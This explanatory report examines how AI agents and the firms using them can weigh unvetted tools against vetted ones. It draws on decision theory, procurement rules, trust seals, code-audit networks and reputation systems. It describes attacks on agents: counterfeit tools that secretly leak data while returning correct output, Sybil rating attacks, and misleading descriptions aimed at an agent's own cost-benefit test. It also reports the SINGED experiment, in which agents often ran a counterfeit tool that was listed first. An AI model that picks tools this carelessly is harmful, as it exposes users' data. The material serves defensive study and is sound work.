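The agent could average over the range from 0.2% to 3%. If every value is equally likely, the average is 1.6%, the expected loss is $8 and the vetted tool is the better choice. If each doubling is equally likely instead, so that the value is as likely to fall between 0.2% and 0.4% as between 1% and 2%, the average is about 1%, the expected loss is about $5 and the unvetted tool is the better choice. There is little evidence for either assumption.

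The firm could instead plan for the worst case, which at its simplest means comparing the worst outcome of each choice and ignoring probabilities. If the firm believes that the vetted tool cannot leak, it would reject the unvetted redactor for both kinds of document, however small the chance of a leak. If it accepts that the vetted tool could leak too, the worst outcome for a confidential file is a loss of $49,910 with the vetted tool and $49,903 with the unvetted one. The firm would then choose the unvetted tool because its worst loss is $7 smaller, even if that tool is a hundred times more likely to leak.

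A more sensible version still uses probabilities but takes the highest plausible one. At 3%, the expected loss on a nearly public paper is $15, so the firm stays with the vetted tool. This approach suits a firm that thinks attackers are targeting its searches. But someone has to choose the top of the range, and a nervous reviewer can always choose a higher number. If the true rate is 0.2%, the firm gives up $6 on every such job.

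An attacker can also exploit the expected-value test, because the agent estimates the $7 gain largely from a description the tool's maker wrote. At a base rate of 0.16%, the expected loss is only $80 even for confidential files, so a malicious redactor would pass the test if it convinced the agent it was worth $100 more than the vetted tool. The firm should instead estimate the gain from its own trials with harmless documents. The estimate of p should also be higher for an unknown tool that is advertised as far better than its rivals.

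### Trying new tools within a budget

A firm that always uses the vetted tool will never find out whether a better one exists. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, studied how to experiment while limiting losses. In a "bandit" problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the reward from the one it picked. In their version, one option is a familiar default, and after every round the learner's total reward must be at least a set fraction of what the default would have earned. Their example is a fictional company that wants to test new website designs but can't afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue at any time.

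The method keeps a running budget, equal to the total reward so far minus 90% of what the default would have earned. Each round, the learner uses the results so far to make an optimistic estimate of each option's reward, and picks the option with the highest estimate. It then uses pessimistic estimates to check whether trying that option could push the budget below zero. If so, it uses the default instead, which adds 10% of the default's reward to the budget.

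A simpler method would use only the default until it had built up enough reward to experiment freely. Wu and colleagues showed that this multiplies the learner's shortfall against the best option, while mixing default use with experiments adds only a limited amount to it. They also proved that no method can avoid an added shortfall of roughly that size.

If the law firm set the same 10% limit, each $90 job with the vetted redactor would add $9 to its budget. Wu and colleagues assume that no option has an average reward below zero. If the worst result of a trial were an unpaid job, the trial would use at most $81 of the budget, which nine vetted jobs would cover. But a leak costs much more than an unpaid job. To stay within the limit even if the first trial leaked, the firm would need to complete 54 vetted jobs before risking a nearly public paper and 5,554 before risking a confidential one.

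That calculation applies the limit to money the firm actually receives, as *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) does. The main version from Wu and colleagues applies it only to average rewards, which permits earlier trials. Their other version, for rewards that can change in any way, even to the learner's disadvantage, could allow for a tool that turns bad, but it incurs a larger penalty and still needs rewards to stay within a known range.

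A more serious problem for the firm is that all of these methods learn from observed rewards. A malicious redactor that returns clean work appears to earn $97 every time, so the learner would come to favor it and keep sending it letters. Conservative bandits are suited to choosing between non-malicious tools of uncertain quality, such as when the firm doesn't know whether the new redactor reads handwriting better. They offer little protection against a tool that hides the harm it does.

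*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) assumes the opposite, that the agent never sees how dangerous its actions were. One mistake may be irreparable, and the agent's only recourse is to ask a mentor what to do. The paper proves that, in general, such an agent is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe unless it keeps asking at a constant rate. If the mentor's behaviour is learnable, however, the agent can ask less and less often and still end up almost as safe as the mentor. A later paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), notes that the goal can also be to limit total irreversible damage, which fits a firm that could survive several leaks.

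The guarantee holds only if an action that was safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones. Attackers can deliberately build tools that break this assumption. The fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter had almost the same description as the real one, so an agent that judged similarity by description would have extended approval of the real tool to the fake. The firm's agent could instead reuse an approval only for a file with the same cryptographic fingerprint, which an attacker can't copy onto different code. But it would then have to ask about every new tool and every update.

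## How do human buyers weigh approved suppliers against better offers?

A firm that doesn't want its agent to ask about every new tool has to decide in advance how much a vetting result should count. Governments and companies have long made the same decision about suppliers. Some use a gate, which excludes any supplier that fails a check, however good its offer. Others use a weighted score, which adds points for the supplier's record to points for quality, so a strong offer can make up for a weak record.

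In an invented example, supplier A scores 70 for quality and 90 for its record, while supplier B scores 90 and 40. If the buyer weights quality at 70% and record at 30%, A gets 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 90 = 76 and B gets 75.

| Weight on quality | A's score | B's score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 78 | 70 | A |
| 70% | 76 | 75 | A |
| 72% | 75.6 | 76 | B |
| 80% | 74 | 80 | B |

The result reverses if the buyer gives quality a weight above about 71.4%, and few buyers could explain choosing 70% over 72%. B could also win at the original weights by raising its quality score from 90 to 92, which is easy if the buyer is an agent that judges quality from the maker's own description.

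A gate that requires a record of at least 50 excludes B even if its quality score is 100. The cut-off is as arbitrary as the weights, since a gate at 40 would let B in. But B can't pass the gate by claiming higher quality.

A weighted score also trades quality against record at the same rate on every purchase, large or small. If quality counts for 70% and record for 30%, one extra point of quality makes up for two and a third fewer points of record. Under the expected-value rule, the law firm would need different weights for confidential files and nearly public papers.

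### Federal buyers use both

US federal agencies first check that a supplier is qualified and then, for many purchases, weigh its record again. The government is rewriting its purchasing rules, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Since 2025 the council in charge of the FAR has published replacement text for each part, and virtually all agencies have adopted it for now, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). In September 2026 the council formally proposed new versions of Part 9, on suppliers' qualifications, and Part 15, on negotiated contracts, but it has given no date for the final rules.

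Part 9 of the *FAR Overhaul* allows agencies to award contracts only to "responsible" suppliers, which must have, among other things, enough money, the capacity to deliver on time, and satisfactory records of performance and integrity. An official who sees no clear sign that a supplier is responsible must reject it. But the official can't judge a supplier responsible or not responsible solely because it has no relevant history. If a supplier recently performed badly, officials presume it is not responsible unless the cause was outside its control or it has corrected the problem.

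A record of 40 could mean that a supplier has often failed or that few people have seen its work. Most unvetted tools have no record rather than a bad one, and an agent that gives both the same low score can't distinguish untested tools from those that have performed badly.

Part 15 of the *FAR Overhaul* covers the choice among the remaining offers. Agencies seek "best value", and one way to get it is a trade-off, in which an agency may pay more for a better proposal if the benefits are worth the extra cost. The agency must normally consider past performance at this stage too, separately from the finding of responsibility. A mediocre record may therefore put a supplier behind its rivals even if it isn't bad enough to exclude the supplier altogether.

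When it invites proposals, the agency must publish its criteria and their relative importance, including whether all the factors other than price, taken together, count for significantly more than price, about the same or significantly less. This makes it harder for an official to pick a favourite and then find weights to justify the choice. *Subpart 15.1*, the older text still in the codified regulation, allows technical merit and past performance to outweigh price by more when the risk of poor performance is greater.

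Another method is "lowest price technically acceptable", in which the cheapest proposal that meets the minimum requirements wins. Civilian agencies may use it only when, among other conditions, they would gain little or nothing from better performance. They must avoid it as far as practicable when they are mainly buying information technology or cybersecurity services. The Defense Department sets similar limits in its own version of Part 15. For an agent, this method would suit choosing a file converter, where the user needs only a correct result. It would suit choosing the law firm's redactor less well, because reading more of the handwriting is valuable.

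*Decoding a Revolution* (Panichelli, 2026) describes two more approaches that the overhaul adds. An agency can take the highest-rated proposal as long as its price is fair and reasonable. It can also buy in phases, with criteria that suppliers must meet to advance. The law firm could similarly try an unvetted redactor in phases, first on dummy files and then on nearly public papers, though this would mainly test how well the tool reads handwriting.

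### Matching the scrutiny to the purchase

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises organisations, in its supply chain security guidance (SP 800-161, revised in 2022), to work out which of their functions matter most, then which systems and components those functions depend on, and then who supplies them. An organisation examines those suppliers most closely and puts the strictest terms in their contracts, while suppliers of things it could easily do without get more basic checks.

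A tool's price is a poor guide to how critical it is. A free redaction tool that receives clients' letters needs more scrutiny than an expensive program that lays out the firm's newsletter.

The federal government vets cloud services through a shared program called FedRAMP. A service goes through one security assessment, and other agencies can then reuse the results. The amount of checking depends on how much harm a breach could do. Under the baselines FedRAMP adopted in 2023, a low-impact service had to meet 156 security controls and a high-impact one 410.

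FedRAMP authorisation has been expensive. In January 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that agencies and cloud companies estimated their costs at between tens of thousands and millions of dollars. Authorisation has also been slow, although the General Services Administration, which runs the programme, reported in 2025 that it had cut the wait from more than a year to about five weeks. That doesn't include the time a company spends preparing or the assessment it needs before it applies.

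Sharing an assessment saves buyers money, but the maker still has to pay for authorisation. If that costs $1 million and the maker earns $5 a job, it needs 200,000 jobs to recover the cost. A large software company may be able to count on that many, unlike the anonymous student who wrote an excellent redactor.

### When a seal points the wrong way

Cheaper certification has its own problem, which Edelman (2009) measured for websites in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*. The company TRUSTe certified sites' privacy practices and let its members display a seal. Edelman took a list of about half a million popular sites from an internet provider and compared the members of TRUSTe and a rival scheme, BBBOnLine, with the other sites.

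Edelman judged the sites by ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested them automatically. The software entered a new email address in each site's sign-up form and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed each site's programs on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware.

| Sites | Rated untrustworthy | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe members | 50 | 924 | 5.4% |
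| Sites without a TRUSTe seal | 13,148 | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy members | 3 | 287 | 1.0% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. But 0.38% of the untrustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.17% of the trustworthy ones. If a seal for tools were equally misleading, then in a registry where 0.16% of tools are malicious, seeing the seal should raise an agent's estimate of the chance that a tool is malicious to about 0.36%.

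The difference remained after Edelman controlled for the sites' traffic and type. Complex sites might have been more likely both to seek a seal and to fail an automated test, so Edelman also looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads. TRUSTe's members still did worse. BBBOnLine's members did better than other sites, but with only three bad sites among them, the difference was not statistically significant.

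A site that visitors have reason to doubt may gain more from a seal than a site they already trust, which could explain why worse sites seek one. TRUSTe's seal was not hard to get, since TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices. It also earned fees from the sites it certified, so it lost revenue when it turned one away. Edelman cites a report of only two revocations in ten years. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and, by its own account, none required a member to change anything.

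Users should eventually learn to ignore such a seal, but Edelman suggests that some learn slowly and that a certifier's good early members protect its reputation for years. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 had a bad rating, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 did. Edelman had no ratings from the earlier years and applied recent ones to the old membership lists, so the trend is reliable only if the sites' quality didn't change. Edelman also had no data on who applied, and so couldn't tell whether bad sites sought the seal or sites grew careless once they had it.

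TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the findings, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Of the four bad members Edelman had named, it said that two were no longer in the programme, one was still certified, and one had never been certified and was on the list because of a database error. Removing the never-certified site would lower the 5.4% only to 5.3%.

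TRUSTe's better argument was that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy. The seal meant that a site disclosed how it used personal data and gave visitors a choice, and a site could do both and still send its users hundreds of emails a week. Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, accepted that the tests didn't match TRUSTe's rules but thought they measured what users cared about. TRUSTe and Edelman can both be right, because a seal can be accurate by its own criteria and still mislead people who think it covers more. An agent therefore needs to know what the vetting party checked as well as who it was.

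BBBOnLine's approach came closer to avoiding the problem. Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and meet about three dozen privacy rules, and evaluators examined each applicant in detail. But BBBOnLine had a backlog, issued only 631 privacy seals and then closed the programme to new applicants. Its separate Reliability seal covered about 50,000 members with less scrutiny, and those members were somewhat less trustworthy. TRUSTe told users in its terms not to rely on its certifications. Edelman suggested making certifiers liable for negligent mistakes and publishing complaints about their members.

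### What approved lists cost

Even an accurate list of approved suppliers tends to favour those already on it. The law firm Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* describes a rule, proposed in June 2026, that would require federal buyers to try suppliers with existing government-wide contracts before going to the open market. The firm expects this to make holding such a contract more important. Buyers save time, but they may never look at a newcomer with a better offer.

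Part 9 includes several rules to guard against this when agencies keep lists of approved products or manufacturers. Before requiring approval, an agency must normally justify it in writing, estimate what testing will cost applicants, and set the least restrictive requirements that meet its needs. It can't contract out the testing to companies that would benefit from a shortage of approved suppliers. If fewer than two manufacturers are likely to compete, the agency must usually advertise for more, and it may pay for a small firm's tests if it expects competition to save enough to cover them.

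A supplier that isn't on the list can still win if it proves before the award that it meets the standards. But the official doesn't have to delay the award to give the supplier time, so this option is less useful to a newcomer that hears about the contract late.

Approvals also go out of date. Agencies must re-examine a product if its maker has changed it enough to make the earlier approval questionable. A supplier can lose its place on the approved list if its factory moves or changes owner and the supplier doesn't ask for a new evaluation. A change of maintainer is the software equivalent, because someone new controls the next version even though the current one stays the same. Agencies must also review the approval requirement itself within seven years, which would be far too long for software that changes every week.

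A promise to recheck approved suppliers helps little if the approver doesn't keep it. TRUSTe said it reviewed members every year, but the FTC (2015), the US consumer-protection agency, alleged that it had skipped more than 1,000 of those reviews between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle, and its chief executive called the problems isolated, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). The company said it had missed under 10% of its reviews, according to Winston & Strawn's *Seal Program TRUSTe Settles FTC Charges*. But a visitor couldn't tell from a seal whether that site's review had been skipped. A list of vetted tools should give the date of each check and the version checked, so that an agent can treat an old approval as expired.

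### What an agent can borrow

An agent can apply a gate almost instantly if people have already vetted the tools. The law firm could allow only vetted tools for confidential files and use a weighted score for nearly public papers. The agent would then need to know which kind of document it had and whether the tool's fingerprint was on the firm's list. The firm should set the weights before the agent searches, for the same reason federal agencies publish theirs.

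The federal rule for unlisted suppliers also works well here. The agent can use the vetted redaction tool now and nominate the better-fitting one for review, which avoids delaying the job and gives new tools a way onto the list.

Other parts of procurement work only because the supplier is an identifiable business with something to lose. An agency can end a contract or bar a supplier from future ones, and before larger awards officials check a database that also lists the bidder's predecessor companies. A skill's maker, however, can often abandon one account and open another. Reputation systems have the same problem with newcomers.

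Contracts also matter because they can let a buyer recover losses. If the firm could recover half of a $50,000 loss from the redactor's maker, the break-even probability for a confidential file would double from 0.014% to 0.028%. The maker would also have a reason to be careful, since it might have to pay. The firm gets neither benefit from a free tool whose maker is anonymous.

Human buyers can judge a supplier better over time because most of its failures eventually show. Goods arrive late or break, and officials record this for the next buyer. But a redaction tool that secretly copies letters could keep an excellent record, because its users might never discover the copying.

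## Can an agent rely on what others say about a tool?

An agent that has never used a tool can still look at what other people and agents report about it. Those reports are limited by what the reporters could observe, and they are worthless if one person wrote them all under invented names. Programmers faced both problems before AI agents existed, when they needed to know whether an encryption key belonged to the person named on it.

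### Vouching for a name

Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting and signing messages, gives each user a pair of keys. The user keeps one secret and publishes the other, which anyone can use to check the user's signature. But anyone can publish a key under somebody else's name. In the 1992 manual, PGP's creator, Phil Zimmermann, proposed a remedy later known as the web of trust, in which users sign each other's keys and each user decides whose signatures to rely on.

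GnuPG, a free program, works the same way. Its handbook section *Validating other keys on your public keyring* gives an example in which Alice checks the fingerprint of Blake's key in person and signs the key. If Blake has signed Chloe's key, and Alice trusts Blake to check keys properly, Alice can accept Chloe's key without meeting Chloe. Blake is then a "trusted introducer".

Alice has to judge both whether the key is Blake's and how carefully Blake checks other people's keys. GnuPG offers four levels for the second judgement: unknown, none, marginal and full. By default, it accepts a key signed by Alice, by one person she fully trusts, or by three people she marginally trusts. The signers' keys must also be valid, and the chain of signatures back to Alice can't be longer than five steps. Alice can change all these numbers.

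Suppose three marginally trusted people would each wrongly sign a fake key one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three would sign the same fake only one time in a thousand. The protection disappears if one person holds all three signing keys. In *How to find and verify a trust path?*, Jägenstedt (2013) asked on a mailing list whether giving marginal trust to every key in the world and requiring n signatures would force an attacker to deceive n people. Daniel Kahn Gillmor replied that it wouldn't, because one person can own many keys and sign with all of them.

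Even when the web of trust works perfectly, it confirms only identity. In GnuPG, a key is valid if it belongs to the person it names, but that person may be careless or a criminal.

### Vouching for code

Two projects apply the same idea to reviews of software packages written in the programming language Rust. One is Mozilla's cargo-vet. Mozilla's *How it Works* explains that when a developer adds or updates a package, cargo-vet checks whether an organisation that the developer's project trusts has audited that code. If none has, it rejects the change and looks for audits by other well-known organisations, which the project can choose to trust. Google, for example, publishes its audits for others to use. If nobody has audited the code, the developer can do so, and often needs to read only what changed since an audited version.

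Each audit applies a stated criterion. Aranya, a software project with its own guidance for auditors, summarises the two that come with cargo-vet. "Safe-to-run" means the package makes no surprising use of files, the network or the system. "Safe-to-deploy" means it also has no serious security vulnerabilities. The law firm could accept the first for a trial on dummy files and require the second for client letters.

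Mozilla made cargo-vet easy to adopt by allowing some shortcuts. Setup takes about five minutes because the tool exempts every package the project already uses. A project can also trust a package's publisher instead of auditing the package. Mozilla's *Trusting Publishers* calls this a heuristic, since the publisher may not have written or reviewed all the code. Such trust must have an expiry date.

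The other project, Crev, is closer to PGP because individuals take part as well as organisations. They sign reviews of packages and judgements of other people. The software starts from one user and follows these judgements from person to person to find everyone whose reviews that user should accept. How to calculate trust across the wider network "remains an open question", according to Crev's documentation.

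Other people's audits could change the law firm's decision. If 0.16% of redactors are malicious, one audit that catches 92% of them barely justifies using the better-fitting redactor for a confidential file. A second audit with the same catch rate cuts the expected loss from about $6.40 to about 51 cents if it is independent, but adds almost nothing if both auditors run the same scanner.

Audits are scarce, though. In *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, Imtiaz and Williams (2022) examined the latest ten updates of the 1,000 most downloaded packages in each of four registries. Only 9.0% of the packages had a full code review for all ten updates. Rust developers surveyed for *Trusting code in the wild* (2024) were unlikely to review changes in the packages they relied on, mostly because reviewing everything is hard. They did consider contributors' reputations when adding or updating a package.

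### Turning reports into a score

The simplest way to measure a reputation is to count good and bad reports. Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed the beta reputation system in 2002, in which

score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

A newcomer with no reports scores 0.5. Eight good reports raise the score to 0.9, and one bad report after that lowers it to about 0.82. The score is the estimated chance that the next report will be good, assuming every success rate was equally likely before any reports came in.

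If every bad report meant a leak, the law firm could compare this score with its break-even probabilities. It would need 70 good reports in a row before sending the unvetted redactor a nearly public paper, and 7,141 before sending a confidential file. A redactor with 98 good reports and no bad ones has the same score, 0.99, for every user. In the terms of *Intelligent AI Delegation*, that public reputation meets the firm's private threshold of trust for court filings but not for client letters.

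The score also counts every job equally, so an agent or tool can inflate its reputation by taking only simple, low-risk work. If all 98 reports concern cleanly typed pages, they provide little evidence of how well the redactor handles handwriting, which is what the firm wants it for. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests replacing the single score with signed credentials, each for a particular skill, such as translating legal documents.

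Starting every new tool at 0.5 is much too harsh, because it implies a 50% chance of harm when even a high estimate for an ordinary month is 3%. An agent could instead start each tool with 624 imaginary good reports and one bad one, which matches a base rate of 0.16%. The firm could then use a new redactor on nearly public papers immediately, but it would need 6,518 real good reports before sending a confidential file.

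Even that many reports would be no evidence against malice if raters can't see the harm. For example, users may not be able to tell that a redaction tool secretly keeps copies. Their ratings can show that the tool reads handwriting well, but the firm should not change its estimate of the chance of a leak because of them.

### Fake crowds

One party can defeat a simple count of endorsements or ratings by creating many false identities, which is called a Sybil attack. With a hundred fake users, the maker of a new redactor can raise its beta score from 0.5 to 0.99. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that fake users also make real warnings harder to notice. One honest bad report would lower the score only to 0.98. Download counts have the same weakness, as the ClawHavoc campaign suggested.

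EigenTrust, which *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) counts among the classical reputation systems for peer-to-peer networks, gives more weight to raters who themselves have good standing. Each party divides its trust among the others according to how its dealings with them went. The score of party j is then

t_j = (1 − a) × Σ t_i × c_ij + a × p_j

Here t_i is the score of each rater i, and c_ij is the share of its trust that i gives to j. The last term ties the scores to a few parties that someone chose to trust in advance. In that term, p_j is party j's share of this initial trust, and a sets how much it counts. A computer starts with provisional scores and applies the formula repeatedly until the scores stop changing.

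Suppose A is the only pre-trusted party and a is 0.2. A gives all its trust to B. B gives three-quarters of its trust to A and a quarter to C, and C gives all its trust to A. The scores settle at 0.51 for A, 0.41 for B and 0.08 for C. Now suppose C creates a false identity, D, and C and D give all their trust to each other.

| Party | Score with three parties | Score after C creates D |
|---|---|---|
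| A, pre-trusted | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| D, C's false identity | | 0.14 |

C has doubled its score by passing trust back and forth between its own accounts. But replacing D with a hundred fake accounts would not raise C's score any further, because the only trust entering the group is the quarter that B gives to C. If B withdrew it, C and all its fake accounts would score zero.

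EigenTrust limits a Sybil attack only if the pre-trusted parties are honest and the parties they vouch for are careful about vouching for others. Its scores are also shares of a total that adds up to 1, so the firm can use them to rank tools but can't treat a score of 0.17 as a probability in its break-even calculation.

### The price of a new name

A bad reputation does little harm to someone who can change names. Suppose the maker of a redaction tool can steal $1,000 worth of data and then return under a new name. Starting again costs the maker nothing if customers treat newcomers as well as established makers. If newcomers earn $5 less on each of their first 200 jobs, starting again costs $1,000, which wipes out the gain from the theft, but every honest newcomer loses $1,000 too.

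Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick proved in 2001 that newcomers' disadvantage is hard to avoid. They modelled a large population whose members meet at random, sometimes make mistakes and can change their names freely. People can still cooperate if newcomers accept worse treatment until they have a record, and no other stable arrangement produces much more cooperation. An entry fee would let people trust newcomers immediately, but it would keep out those who expect to earn little, such as the student who gives away an excellent redactor. Friedman and Resnick also considered giving each person a single pseudonym that they can't replace, but someone would have to make sure that no one gets two.

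Firms can also be too cautious about new tools. If every firm waited for 70 good reports before trying a redactor, no new redactor would ever get any reports. A firm redacting nearly public papers doesn't need to wait, because the better fit is already worth the risk at a base rate of 0.16%, and the firm can then leave a report for others. But a record built this way covers only low-stakes jobs, and some tools behave well until people trust them with higher-stakes work.

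### ERC-8004, an open registry in practice

A large test of open ratings for agents began on 29 January 2026, when ERC-8004 went live on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. ERC-8004 gives agents identities there and lets others post feedback about them, but leaves outside services to turn that feedback into reliable scores. The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) had an agent authorise each client to give feedback when it accepted the client's task. The live version lets any account rate an agent, except accounts registered as the agent's owner or operator. An owner can get round this by opening another account.

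Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected all the agent registrations and feedback on three blockchains (Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base) up to 13 May. They found about 173,000 registered agents and 155,000 feedback records. Between 98.7% and 100% of the feedback records on each chain had neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of payment that clients normally use for these agents.

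The numbers in the feedback often didn't measure the same thing. Some reviewers used a scale of 0 to 5 and others 0 to 100, sometimes under the same label, and several hundred records reported revenue in dollars. The registry's summary takes a plain average of whatever records the caller selects. Since the registry accepts almost any number, one record can move an unfiltered average to almost any value. The most-rated agent had 1,552 records averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average to zero.

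Capping each rating at 100 wouldn't have helped much. An attacker needs n × (90 − m) / 10 ratings of 100, rounded up, to raise an agent with n ratings from an average of m to a target of 90. An agent with four ratings averaging 85 needs two. The median agent needed one, so attacking it cost no more than the fee for posting one record.

| Blockchain | Rated agents | Median cost of a fabricated record | Reviewers suspected of being Sybils | Rated agents with no feedback after their removal |
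|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 1,559 | $0.055 | 73.5% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 4,310 | $0.0042 | 59.2% | 77.9% |
| Base | 28,592 | $0.0027 | 90.6% | 86.8% |

Xiong and colleagues suspected reviewers whose accounts had first received money from the same source, directly or through other accounts. That doesn't prove the accounts had the same owner, since a service might fund accounts for many independent users. But the largest groups of these accounts also moved from agent to agent, reusing the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion.

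Among agents that still had some feedback after the removals, the suspected Sybils had raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. The study didn't measure whether anyone lost money by relying on these scores. But on Base, the median agent had received about 70 cents in payments, 259 times the cost of changing its score.

### Making a reputation expensive to fake

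Xiong and colleagues recommend several repairs, which they have not tested. One replaces the average rating with the median, so that a single extreme rating can't decide the score. An attacker would then need roughly as many fake ratings as there are honest ones. For an agent with 1,552 records, that would cost about $4 at Base's prices, so a median helps only if fake identities are also hard to create or have limited influence.

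One proposal is to cap the combined influence of reviewers whose money comes from the same source, which assumes that attackers can't hide where their money came from. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes binding every agent to a human, so that others could see which agents belong to the same person. This works only if someone reliable checks who the humans are and attackers can't use other people's identities.

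Another fix is to require each review to refer to a real payment or task. But an attacker can pay its own tool and get the money back, minus a transaction fee of about two cents. Reviewers could also put down a deposit, which they lose if someone successfully disputes their review. This works only if someone can prove the review wrong, which is difficult when a redactor secretly copies letters.

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses only payments, not reviews, and counts only those that connect to a buyer's existing suppliers. Suppose the law firm has paid a translation service $4, and another customer has paid that service $8 and a new redactor $8. In the simplest version, trust flows from the firm through the service and the other customer to the redactor. The smallest payment on the route limits the flow, so the redactor's rating is 4.

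An attacker can create fake customers who pay its own redactor any amount, since it gets the money back. But to join the route, those customers must also pay the translation service, and the attacker can't recover that money. It therefore can't buy a rating higher than the amount it spends with honest suppliers, no matter how many identities it creates.

Ramji and colleagues tested this on 813 buyers' payments to online services. With their best version, an attacker would have to spend $8,259, about 20% of everything those buyers had spent, to rank first for all of them. The same attack would cost $358 under a common method that counts shared customers. The two methods were about equally good at predicting which new service a buyer would pay next, though that doesn't show whether the buyer chose well.

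The protection is much weaker against an attack on one buyer. An attacker could rank first for the largest buyer, which had spent $12,612, by spending only $291. A thief might pay that for a chance at files whose loss would cost the law firm $50,000. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker controls none of the buyer's existing suppliers and that no honest customer has paid the malicious tool. A redactor that does good work but keeps copies of the files would break the second assumption as soon as an honest customer paid for it. The method can't rate free tools, and a new service stays unrated until a customer of one of the buyer's suppliers pays for it.

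*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits how much buyers can lose instead of trying to produce an accurate score. Each agent extends a fixed amount of trust, in money, to others it has dealt with. A payment goes through only if there is enough unused trust on a path from the buyer to the seller. If two honest agents extend $10 each to a malicious one, honest buyers can have at most $20 at risk with that agent and all its false identities combined. The limit held in tests with up to 10,000 false identities.

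This system depends on a set of honest parties, chosen at the start, who are the first source of trust. A new seller can buy some of that trust with a non-refundable fee of the same amount, so a malicious newcomer pays a dollar for each dollar of payments it puts at risk. Like the entry fees Friedman and Resnick discussed, this fee has a drawback for honest newcomers with little money. Approving a common payment also costs 4 to 21 cents, while the median payment in the data Ramji and colleagues collected was one cent.

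A seller earns more trust each time a buyer rates a payment positively, so a redactor that hides its copying could keep raising its limit. The limit also covers only what buyers pay. If the law firm pays a malicious redactor $3 to process a confidential letter, AgentValve counts only $3 as at risk, but the leak costs the firm $50,000.

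## What do agents choose when several tools would do the job?

A good audit or rating helps only if the agent considers it when choosing a tool. SINGED, the September 2026 experiment inspired by the fake Privacy Filter, is the closest look so far at how agents choose between tools that look interchangeable. The agents nearly always finished the task, but in one in nine runs they did so with a tool that secretly did something forbidden.

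### Three tools with the same output

Xu and colleagues gave each agent an ordinary request, such as redacting a document, and a list of three tools with similar names. One was the intended tool, and another was a harmless community alternative. The third was a functional counterfeit, which returns the same correct output as a legitimate tool but also does something forbidden.

There were five kinds of task. In redaction, speech transcription and paper retrieval, the counterfeit tool sent a network request that stood in for leaking the user's data. In archive unpacking, it wrote a file outside the target folder, and in table conversion, it read an unrelated file. The agent could read every tool's code before installing it, but nothing marked the counterfeit as such, and the user's request never mentioned security.

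The researchers first ran all three tools on fixed inputs and kept the set only if the outputs matched and only the counterfeit took the forbidden action. They then scored each run with two separate checks, comparing the output with the expected result and using logs from an isolated environment to record which tool ran and what it did. The counterfeit appeared equally often in first, second and third position.

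### The pull of the first result

The main test covered 20 model releases, with 75 trials each. Agents completed the task in 1,412 of the 1,500 trials. They ran the counterfeit in 167 trials, all of which produced a correct output. Their success rate was 94% if every correct output counts, and 83% if runs that used the counterfeit count as failures.

The counterfeit was first in the list in 162 of the 167 trials in which agents ran it. Agents ran it in 32% of trials when it came first and 0.5% when it came second or third, although the order carried no information about safety.

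| Model release | Ran the counterfeit (of 75) | Ran it when it came first (of 25) | Compared all three tools (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Mini Code | 25 | 23 | 0 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 23 | 23 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 22 | 22 | 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 20 | 17 | 3 |
| MiniMax M3 | 2 | 2 | 72 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 15 | 15 | 26 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 71 |

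The models at the top of the table did little better than an agent that always took the first tool, which would have run the counterfeit 25 times. Seven releases never ran it: the three in the table, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Grok 4.6 and HY 4 Preview. Llama 4 Maverick's count looks low only because it completed just six tasks, four of them with the counterfeit.

One in three tools in this test was harmful, compared with perhaps one in several hundred in a large registry, so the 11% figure doesn't estimate how often agents run malicious tools in practice. The effect of position is more likely to carry over to real registries. It gives attackers a strong reason to manipulate search rankings, as someone apparently did by inflating the fake Privacy Filter's downloads and likes.

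### Comparing before choosing

An earlier part of the study, with four models and 180 trials, suggests why position matters so much. Agents ran a counterfeit in 27 of the 79 trials where they inspected only one tool, and in none of the 101 where they compared all three. But the agents chose how much to inspect, so something else about those trials could explain the difference.

Xu and colleagues therefore repeated the 60 trials in which the counterfeit came first, adding an instruction to compare all three tools. Counterfeit runs fell from 27 to 0.

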